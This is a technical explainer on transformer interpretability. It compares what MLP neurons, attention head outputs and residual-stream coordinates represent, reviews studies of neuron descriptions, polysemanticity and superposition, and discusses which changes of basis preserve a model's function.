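# Do findings about MLP neurons hold for attention outputs and the residual stream?

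## The parts of a transformer and what counts as a neuron in each

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. Most of what they know about single numbers comes from the hidden units in the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers simply call neurons. Some of these findings are about how many neurons have an adequate description and how many concepts have a neuron that picks them out. Others show that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The question is whether these findings also hold for the output of the model's attention layers and for the running total that researchers call the residual stream. The model computes the numbers in each place differently, but papers have used the word "neuron" for all of them.

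### One token through one layer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, that is, a list of numbers, at each token position. The vector starts out as an embedding, which the model looks up for the token, and then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

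$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through, after attention and before the MLP. Substituting each layer's equations into the next gives a plain sum of the embedding $h_0$ and everything the layers have added:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

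Both forms leave out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each part takes it in.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, is a convenient example. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP with 14,336 hidden units, and its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. Consider the last token, "is", in the prompt "The capital of France is" as it enters the tenth layer.

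What arrives is a vector of 4,096 numbers: the embedding of "is" plus everything the first nine layers have added at that position. Each of the 32 heads computes a query vector from it and compares the query with a key vector from every position so far. The comparison yields attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions:

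$$z^r_t = \sum_{t' \le t} A^r_{t,t'}\, W^r_V\, h_{t'}$$

In this formula, $r$ is the index of the head, $t$ is the position of "is", $A$ holds the attention weights, and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces value vectors. The result is the head output, a vector of 128 numbers (4,096 divided by 32). If a head puts nearly all its weight on "France", its output is close to the value vector of "France". Llama's heads share eight sets of keys and values, four heads to a set, but each head has its own queries and therefore its own output.

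A further matrix for each head, $W_O^r$, expands those 128 numbers to 4,096. The sum over heads is the attention output, which the layer adds to the stream:

$$a_t = \sum_r W^r_O\, z^r_t$$

Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the textbook method, which stacks the head outputs end to end and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. In Llama, the stack and the attention output are easy to confuse because both are 4,096 numbers long. The 130th number in the stack comes only from the second head, while the 130th number in the attention output mixes all 32 heads.

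The MLP comes next. It takes in the updated and rescaled stream, $x$, and computes

$$u = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,u$$

The first two matrices each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The 14,336 products in $u$ are the MLP activations, and each of them is one MLP neuron. The last matrix turns them into 4,096 numbers, the MLP output $m$. Each neuron has a fixed vector of 4,096 weights in that matrix, and its contribution to $m$ is its activation times that vector, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) sets out. The layer adds $m$ to the stream, which then passes to layer eleven.

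| Place | Width in Llama 3.1 8B | What one number is |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | one entry of the running sum so far |
| Head output | 128 per head | one entry of a weighted sum of value vectors |
| Attention output | 4,096 | a sum over all 32 heads |
| MLP activations | 14,336 | one MLP neuron |
| MLP output | 4,096 | a weighted sum of all 14,336 neurons in the layer |

The whole model has 458,752 MLP neurons (32 layers times 14,336). By the last layer, all of them have added to the same 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, an average of 112 neurons per coordinate, not counting the attention heads.

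### What papers mean by "neuron"

Much recent work uses "neuron" to mean an MLP activation, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) does too, but acknowledges that the term can refer to a single dimension of any activation.

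Other papers use "neuron" for an entry of the MLP output. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026), a study of a small model of Python code, uses it for one of the 2,048 entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and excludes the hidden layer. Six months later, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses it for a unit inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity, and lists attention and the residual stream as not measured. In tests by Arora and colleagues, using MLP outputs made circuits (sets of units that together produce a behaviour) about a hundred times larger. They point out that earlier work on circuits had used MLP outputs when it compared neurons with learned features.

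An older line of language research uses the word even more broadly. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used "neuron" for individual dimensions of the vector representations in translation and language models. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any component. By this definition, a layer of BERT base, an early transformer, has 768 neurons in its output, and each attention head has 64. The output of a whole transformer layer is the residual stream at that point, so each neuron in that output is a coordinate of the stream. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) noted the difference between this usage and the MLP one.

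Papers still differ in what they call a neuron. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 4,096 neurons per layer for Llama 3.1 8B, over 33 layers. Those numbers fit the residual stream, read once at the embedding and once after each of the 32 layers. The number of neurons per layer is often the quickest way to tell which part of the model a paper means. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 can only refer to the MLP activations, but 4,096 could refer to the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output, so the reader needs other details to tell which. The least confusing convention is to use "neuron" only for MLP activations and "coordinate" for one stored number anywhere else.

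### Polysemanticity and superposition

A basis is a set of directions sufficient to describe every vector in a space, and the standard basis is the one whose coordinates are the stored numbers. In the standard basis, the vector (3, 4) has coordinates 3 and 4. In the basis formed by (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are also at right angles to each other, the same vector has coordinates 5 and 0. Changing the basis loses no information, but it can completely change what each number appears to track. Researchers call a basis privileged when the architecture or the training treats its directions differently from arbitrary ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis and holds that it makes no sense to ask whether a coordinate in any other basis is interpretable.

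Polysemanticity is the observation that a unit responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, by storing them as directions that are not quite at right angles. (A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the model represents; the field has no agreed definition.) Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often present together, but it stored more than two when each feature was rare, with some interference between them.

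Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. If a model has two coordinates and represents "this is a date" along (0.6, 0.8) and "this is French" along (−0.8, 0.6), each feature changes both coordinates, so both coordinates are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two features fit into two dimensions at right angles. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own coordinate.

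Whether superposition can occur without polysemanticity is more contentious. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote in a glossary quoted by *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that superposition in neurons implies polysemanticity, though not the other way round, and Barez and colleagues agree. They are right if any trace of a feature counts, because five features in two coordinates must leave at least one coordinate carrying a trace of three or more. But a trace may be too faint to count as a response. Suppose a space of 4,096 coordinates holds 10,000 features, each made up of entries of +1/64 or −1/64 at random. Every feature then has length one, and any two are close to perpendicular. Each feature shifts each coordinate by only a sixty-fourth of the feature's strength, so a test that ignores shifts below a tenth of that strength would find no coordinate that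 responds to any single feature, and would therefore miss the superposition. A coordinate that looks blank is thus weak evidence about how much the model stores, and a coordinate with mixed meanings may reflect only an unhelpful choice of axes.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

Researchers who want to look past the stored coordinates usually turn to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activation vectors from one place in the model. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few that remain:

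$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Standard training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total activity in $f$, and λ sets the balance. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, includes some eight times as wide as their input, with 32,768 features for a stream of 4,096 coordinates. Each feature has its own direction in the original space, and researchers can describe it much as they would a neuron. However, the features belong to a second network that only approximates the first. Barez and colleagues also caution that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

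Ablation tests whether a unit matters to the model, since a unit can be active without mattering. The experimenter replaces the unit's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, then runs the model again and checks what it does worse. Zero is simpler, but if the unit is rarely zero in normal use, part of the damage comes from giving later layers an unusual input. The effect of ablation also depends on where the unit is. Zeroing an MLP neuron removes one fixed vector, scaled by the activation, from the MLP output. Zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream after layer ten removes one entry of the embedding and of everything that ten layers have added. Sajjad and colleagues also point out that several units may carry a concept jointly, and there are far too many combinations to ablate them all.

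### Two kinds of coverage

Explanation coverage is the share of units for which someone has found an adequate description. Concept coverage is the share of concepts on a stated list that at least one unit picks out. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish methods that take a neuron and look for its concept ("concept search") from methods that take a concept and look for its neurons ("neuron search"). Explanation coverage measures how often concept search succeeds, and concept coverage measures how often neuron search does. In the toy model below, "yes" means the unit is active on the concept and inactive otherwise.

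| | Dates | French | Python code | Negation | City names | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | yes | – | – | – | – | dates |
| Unit 2 | yes | – | – | – | – | dates |
| Unit 3 | – | yes | – | – | – | French |
| Unit 4 | – | – | – | – | – | closing brackets |
| Unit 5 | – | – | – | – | – | none found |

Four of the five units have a good description, so explanation coverage is 80 per cent. Only two of the five concepts, dates and French, have a unit, so concept coverage is 40 per cent. Concept coverage is lower because units 1 and 2 duplicate each other and unit 4 tracks something that is not on the list. The gap would reverse if we added one unit for each of the three missing concepts and 995 units that nobody can describe. Concept coverage would then be 100 per cent and explanation coverage would be below 1 per cent.

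Both figures depend on rules that the researcher sets. Explanation coverage depends mainly on the score at which an explanation counts as adequate. Feldhus and Kopf cite an effort to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in which about 1,000 reached a score of 0.8 out of 1, and a lower threshold would have included more. Concept coverage depends mainly on the list of concepts. These rules matter more when units are polysemantic. If unit 5 responded to both Python code and city names, the researcher would have to decide whether a two-part description is adequate, and whether the unit counts as picking out either concept when its response doesn't distinguish them.

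Software testers use a similar phrase, "neuron coverage", for the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs pushes above a chosen threshold at least once. It measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the network. A few sentences that activated all five toy units would score 100 per cent, even though unit 5 would remain unexplained. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses "semantic coverage" for the number of distinct concepts associated with a single neuron, which is closer to a measure of polysemanticity.

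## What studies of MLP neurons have found

### Describing every neuron

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to describe a whole model, GPT-2 XL, automatically. They showed GPT-4 passages of text marked with one neuron's activations and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real values. About 1,000 neurons, or roughly a third of one per cent of the total, scored at least 0.8. The "vast majority" scored poorly, and OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting.

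A low score did not prove that a neuron had no meaning, because the neuron might respond to too many things for one short description, or to something people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and its scores rose when it revised them using counterexamples. High scores were unreliable too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. It also tested whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. Even for the most confident explanations, error rates were high and the neurons played little to no causal part.

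Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did the same for every MLP neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model described above. Their method collects the texts on which a neuron is most active, has a language model propose 25 descriptions, and keeps the one that best predicts activations on other texts. Scores can vary widely between candidates. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Activations in Llama can be negative or positive, so each neuron gets one description for each direction. One neuron was most negative on texts about the Pacific Northwest and most positive on mentions of the east coast or the eastern Sierra.

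On a subset of neurons that people also described by hand, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for the human ones. The score is a correlation, so 0.61 corresponds to a little over a third of the variance. It was also measured on a favourable sample, the 20 texts that activate the neuron most plus five random ones. Choi and colleagues note that the neurons with the most influence on an output often have activations below that top range, where the description may not apply. Every neuron in Llama now has a description, produced for under five cents each, but how many are adequate depends partly on how much of the neuron's activation range they have to fit.

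### Several descriptions per neuron

Newer methods allow a neuron more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, this produced descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

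To test a description, PRISM has a language model write ten texts about the concept and compares the neuron's average activation on them with its average on 1,000 control texts. The result is an AUC, the probability that a text about the concept activates the neuron more than a control text does, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The test covered 60 neurons from each model.

| Descriptions tested | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
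|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description, by the method of Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | – |
| One description, by a 2025 method that also uses the neuron's effect on outputs | – | 0.55 |
| Descriptions borrowed from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 | – |
| Descriptions borrowed from other neurons, average of five | 0.52 | – |

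The best-of-five figures are inflated, because five descriptions have five chances to score well by luck. Even borrowed descriptions, which should be unrelated to the neuron, scored 0.65 in GPT-2 XL when only the best one counted. The fair comparison is therefore 0.85 against 0.65, still a clear gain. In Llama, the average description scored only slightly above chance. This may be partly because the test averages activations over a whole text, so a neuron that responds strongly to one word in a long passage has a low average.

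PRISM also measures a neuron's polysemanticity by how similar its five descriptions are. In Llama, the five were often about as different as five descriptions drawn at random from the whole set. Llama's neurons may respond to a very wide range of things, but this result is weak evidence of polysemanticity. The descriptions had an average AUC of 0.52, and descriptions that are mostly wrong would also differ from one another. So would the descriptions of a neuron that tracks a word form shared by unrelated texts.

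*NeuronScope* lets the number of meanings vary from neuron to neuron. A language model lists everything that might activate the neuron, splits the list into single conditions and groups the similar ones. It then rewrites each group's description over as many as five rounds, guided by how well each version predicts the activations. The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the prediction scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, though the scores were compared only with those of the same method without rewriting. All these numbers come from the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model, and those neurons are unlikely to be typical.

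Some of the meanings counted are also closely related. Choi and colleagues' method described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain U.S. cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, often in connection with a university. NeuronScope split this single description into the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) would call such a neuron faceted, like one that responds to knives, forks and spoons. They reserve "polysemantic" for neurons whose triggers share no meaning, such as dice and poetry, but say that the line between the two is subjective. A count of five meanings per neuron therefore does not measure how often one neuron responds to unrelated things.

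### Looking for a neuron for each concept

Gurnee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They chose more than 100 properties of text, including its language, parts of speech and facts about the people it mentions, and looked for neurons that track them. They used seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their tool was a sparse probe, a classifier that predicts from a layer's MLP activations $a$ whether a property is present, but can use at most $k$ of them:

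$$\hat z = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top a + b), \qquad \lVert w\rVert_0 \le k$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. When $k$ is 1, the probe can use only one neuron. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it detects).

The clearest successes were neurons that detect the kind of text the model is reading. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in Go code or in U.S. patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2 per cent, so a model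 can evidently depend very little on a neuron that picks out a concept very well.

The effect of model size varied by concept. For some facts about people, only the larger models had a good single neuron, while results for parts of speech and compound words barely changed with size. A larger model can also replace a neuron for a broad concept with several for narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, for example, that neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting might replace one neuron for words in capitals. A study that tests a fixed list of concepts would count this as a loss, even though the model now makes finer distinctions.

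High scores also depend on the examples in the test. One neuron scored above 0.95 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of the rest were section headings, which the test barely included. The French neuron sometimes responded to French names in English text. Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because a rare second trigger may never appear in the sample.

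One experiment bears directly on other parts of the model. For 21 compound words, it compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The neurons gave higher F1 scores. The multiplication preserves the information in the layer, so the result suggests that individual neurons are a better place to look for concepts than arbitrary mixtures of them. However, the random matrix stretched the space as well as rotating it, and the test covered only one type of concept.

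### Token detectors and dead neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used a much simpler list of concepts, the tokens in the model's vocabulary. They studied models from Meta's OPT family with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU as their nonlinearity, so a neuron's activation is either zero or positive, and no threshold is needed to decide whether the neuron is active.

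A neuron counted as a token detector if at least 95 per cent of its activations came from one to five tokens, each of which activated it at least 95 per cent of the times it appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons. Most detected variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Together, the detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens, and neurons in different layers mostly detected different tokens.

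That model has about 2.4 million MLP neurons. The detectors are about 0.2 per cent of them but cover roughly a fifth of the vocabulary, so concept coverage here far exceeds the share of neurons with a simple description. This is close to the easiest possible case, because the embedding already identifies the token and leaves the neuron little to compute. Coverage could be much lower for concepts that depend on context, such as sarcasm or the subject of a sentence.

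The detectors also affect the model's output, which a description of what activates them would miss. More than 80 per cent of them add a vector to the residual stream that points away from the tokens that activate them. One neuron that detects "weather" makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word and "weather" less likely. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing the current word from the residual stream to make way for the next one.

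In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were confined to the first half of the network, where the token detectors were also common. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Explanation coverage depends on whether dead neurons are counted. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 700 are dead and 150 have good descriptions, coverage is 15 per cent of all neurons but 50 per cent of the active ones.

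Other neurons responded to position in the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons were each active over certain ranges of positions, regardless of the content, and together they covered every position. Describing neurons only by words and topics would leave all ten unexplained.

None of these categories automatically applies to newer models. Llama's MLP activations are seldom exactly zero, so a researcher has to decide how small a value counts as inactive. The same problem comes up wherever a model has no ReLU, and it matters a great deal in the next set of studies.

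### Concept coverage in code models

Unlike ordinary languages, programming languages have a complete list of grammatical concepts. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam used 106 concepts from Python: 43 types of syntax, such as loops and import statements, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list". Wilam found at least one unit for each concept. Given the method, this result is much weaker than full concept coverage.

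Wilam wrote 50 code snippets for each of 1,276 pairings of a syntax type with a built-in object, 63,800 in all. (The paper gives 1,276 as the product of 43 and 63, but that product is 2,709, so the snippets seem to cover fewer than half of the possible pairings.) Wilam recorded the 2,048 outputs of each MLP layer at the last token of each snippet. A unit counts as active if its absolute value exceeds a threshold, and it is kept for a pairing only if it is active in a set share of the 50 snippets. The set for the concept "import" consists of the units kept whichever built-in object appears with it. Wilam repeated this with three thresholds and three required shares, and no concept's set was empty in any of these settings.

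A unit that is active on all Python code would pass this test for every concept, so one such unit per layer would give all 106 concepts a non-empty set without distinguishing any of them. Wilam correctly argues that random patterns of the same density would leave almost nothing after so many intersections, but real activations are not independent across snippets, and an intersection keeps units that are highly active on all of them.

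Wilam's comparison with "checker" snippets is more informative. These snippets contain a keyword outside its usual role, such as the word "break" in a comment. Units that are active for the real construct but not for the checker are "concept-only". The headline figure is that up to 62.5 per cent of the most active units are concept-only. That figure represents 10 of 16 units, pooled over six keywords, in one layer at the highest threshold. Across layers, the average for syntax concepts at that threshold was about 10 per cent. In the layer with the 62.5 per cent figure, the 34 built-in objects that Wilam could test had no concept-only units.

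Even a concept-only unit may not be specific to its concept, since the checker rules out only the bare keyword. Wilam found that the sets for "import", "from … import", "break", "continue", "pass" and "assert" resemble one another, and suggests that the model groups them because each is a complete statement with no nested code. Any units that the sets for "import" and "break" share cannot be used to tell "import" from "break", and under the stricter rule in the toy table above they would not count as covering either.

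The choice of model and units limits the result further. OpenAI trained this model with most of its weights held at zero, and unlike in ordinary models, most values in its MLP outputs are exactly zero on any given input. The units are coordinates of the MLP output, so the study provides no direct evidence about the neurons inside the layer. Wilam also ran no ablations.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, applied the method to two dense models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and added Rust as a second language. The follow-up still reads only MLP outputs at the last token, over 28 and 32 layers respectively. In these models, the lowest threshold left the sets "trivially full", and every unit that passed the threshold did so on all 50 variants, so the consistency requirement had no effect. A non-empty set therefore means very little in a dense model. Wilam relied instead on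 the highest threshold and on the concept-only share of each set. The two models agreed moderately on how concepts ranked by this share, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.

The more important additions are the checks:

- **Ablation.** Wilam zeroed the concept-only units in Qwen on Python code and compared the damage with that from an equal number of random units. For "import", "try", "while" and "assert", the concept-only units did clearly more specific damage. Two more concepts showed small effects in the same direction, and "break" failed, with random units doing more.
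- **Linear probes.** Classifiers with access to the whole vector told real constructs from checkers with 97.6 to 99.7 per cent accuracy in every layer of Qwen. They succeeded even for concepts with so few concept-only units that ablation had no measurable effect.
- **A permutation test.** Nine Rust keywords connected with types shared far more units than random groups of keywords did. Of three other proposed groups, two were borderline and one was no better than random.

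The ablation results are evidence that the model uses some of these sets of units. But the sets are large, and the one for "try" had 473 units, about an eighth of the 3,584 outputs in a Qwen layer. This suggests that many coordinates represent a concept together. The probe results also suggest this, since the probes find nearly every distinction in the full vector, including those that the unit sets miss. Neither study repeats the analysis in a rotated basis, so neither can show that the stored coordinates are better than any others.

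### How neurons combine

Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with compound words shows most clearly why a good detector can still be polysemantic. They looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other phrases, and did the same for 20 other compounds. For every compound, they found many individual neurons that almost perfectly separated it from its component words in other phrases. On a broader sample of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

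The model can still recover the right phrase by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer were all active on "social security", but their other triggers differed. Any one of them could be more active on some unrelated phrase, but their sum was higher for "social security" than for almost anything else in the data. Only one phrase can end at a given token, so phrase features rarely interfere with each other and are well suited to superposition. Gurnee and colleagues infer from the weights that superposition is substantially more common in the first quarter of MLP layers than in later ones.

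Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for such groups without a list of concepts. They recorded the MLP activations of one layer on many tokens in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted group of neurons. The method keeps only the largest weights in each group and sets the others to zero. $Y$ holds the amount of each feature in each token. These amounts cannot be negative, so the method can build a token's activations only by adding groups, although weights within a group can be negative.

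Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the seven days of the week in GPT-2 shared a core of neurons, and that each day also had some neurons of its own. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (3, 2, 0) on "Monday" and (3, 0, 2) on "Tuesday". With two features, the method can represent each day separately, and the first neuron belongs to both features. With only one, the best fit is (3, 1, 1), a general feature for days. The researchers then amplified different groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and measured how the score (logit) for each day as the next word changed.

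| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.4 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Tuesday's own | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Thursday's own | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday's own | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | +2.4 | +0.7 |

The core neurons raise every day. Tuesday's own neurons work mainly by lowering the other six days, while Thursday's mostly raise Thursday. A method designed to find several meanings might give a core neuron five different descriptions, but the neuron has a single general role here. The neurons for "social security" differ from the core neurons because their triggers have no common meaning. Both kinds of neuron would look polysemantic in a count of triggers.

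In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than 75 per cent of the features responded more to sentences about their concept than to neutral ones. This is a weak test, since any positive difference passes. The steering results are stronger. When Shafran and colleagues amplified a feature and had a language model judge the resulting text, their neuron groups produced the intended concept more successfully than features from publicly available SAEs, and often matched a method that learns from labelled examples. But they extracted fewer than 500 features per layer, and a Llama layer has 14,336 neurons. It is not yet known whether such groups can account for most of what a layer represents.

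### Claims to test elsewhere

The non-empty sets in *CSP-Atlas* are too weak a result to be worth looking for elsewhere, because almost any part of a model could produce them. Five other claims are specific enough to check in attention outputs and the residual stream:

1. Automated descriptions predict a typical unit's strongest activations moderately well, but give a near-complete account of very few units.
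2. Some single units pick out a concept, such as French text or a particular word, and stored units do this better than random directions in the same space.
3. Such detectors can be a tiny share of all units and still cover a large share of a simple list of concepts.
4. Many units respond to unrelated things, especially in early layers.
5. Small groups of units can separate concepts that their individual members confuse, and related concepts share some of the same units.

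## What the architecture implies about individual coordinates

All five claims treat a stored number as a natural unit of the model. In some parts of a transformer, that choice is arbitrary. A researcher can mix the coordinates of a vector together and adjust the weights on either side to compensate, and the new model will give exactly the same output as the old one for every input. Its coordinates will respond to different things, though, so the architecture alone gives no reason to expect one coordinate to mean anything in particular.

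Yao, Li and Liu (2026) turn this into a rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a change to the weights preserves the model's function but alters a quantity computed from its activations, that quantity is a property of the weights, not of the function. For example, if coordinate 130 of some vector detects French with an F1 score of 0.95, and mixing the coordinates without changing the model's function lowers the score to 0.6, then the 0.95 reflected how this model happens to store the vector.

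The simplest case is two matrices in a row:

$$BAx = (BS^{-1})(SA)x$$

The vector between the matrices changes from $Ax$ to $SAx$, and the result stays the same. $S$ can be any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo), including one that mixes all the coordinates. In a real model, the possible choices of $S$ depend on which operations come between the two matrices.

### MLP neurons

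In an MLP, a nonlinearity stands between them. Take a layer with two ReLU neurons and suppose, for simplicity, that both of its matrices leave their input unchanged, so that the output is just $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The earlier example of a change of basis, which turned (3, 4) into (5, 0), corresponds to the rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Building $R$ into the first matrix and its inverse $R^\top$ into the second gives $R^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Rx)$. For the input (5, 10), the output matches the original layer's. The rotated vector is (11, 2), ReLU leaves it unchanged because both numbers are positive, and rotating back gives (5, 10). But the input (5, −5) rotates to (−1, −7), and ReLU sets both numbers to zero, so the output is (0, 0) instead of the original layer's (5, 0). With GELU, the smoother nonlinearity in GPT-2, the rotated layer gives about (−0.10,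 −0.13) instead of (5, 0).

Rotating the activations after the nonlinearity doesn't get around this. The output matrix could undo such a rotation, but the model has no matrix in the right place to perform it, so the rotation would need an extra operation. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which presents a method for storing models at lower precision, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb this rotation.

Reordering the neurons still preserves the MLP's function, as does rescaling them if they use ReLU. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input doubles its activation, so halving its output weights restores the original function. This rescaling doesn't work for GELU, because GELU(1) is 0.84 and GELU(2) is 1.95, more than twice as much. Neither reordering nor rescaling mixes neurons, so if one neuron detects "weather" before the change, one neuron still detects it afterward.

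The scale and sign of a neuron's activation are slightly freer to change in Llama's MLPs. Each activation is the product of a gate, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, and a second number, $p$, from the "up" matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that one can multiply a neuron's weights in the up matrix by a constant $c$ and divide its weights in the down matrix by $c$, leaving the gate as it is. If $c$ is −1, the neuron's sign flips. For example, if the gate is 2 and $p$ is −3, the activation is −6 and the neuron adds −6 times its output vector to the stream. After the flip, the activation is +6 and the output vector points the other way, so the neuron still adds the same vector to the stream. Choi and colleagues' two descriptions per Llama neuron, one for each sign, could therefore be swapped without changing what the model computes. A rule such as "active above 1" is also arbitrary,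 since rescaling can move activations across the threshold. A positive $c$ preserves the ranking of texts by activation, and a negative $c$ reverses it.

Gating also removes some freedom. According to *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026), a layer with no SiLU would allow the two factors to swap roles, or one to grow while the other shrinks. Putting SiLU on only one of them rules out both. Even without SiLU, the multiplication prevents us from rotating the factors without changing the result. Multiplying (5, 0) by (5, 0) entry by entry gives (25, 0). If we first rotate both vectors to (3, −4), the product is (9, 16), which rotates back to (−7.4, 16.8).

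### Head outputs

Between a head's value matrix and its output matrix there is only a weighted sum. Each attention weight is a single number that multiplies a whole value vector, so $S$ passes straight through:

$$W_O S^{-1}\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\,S\,W_V h_{t'} \;=\; W_O\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\,W_V h_{t'}$$

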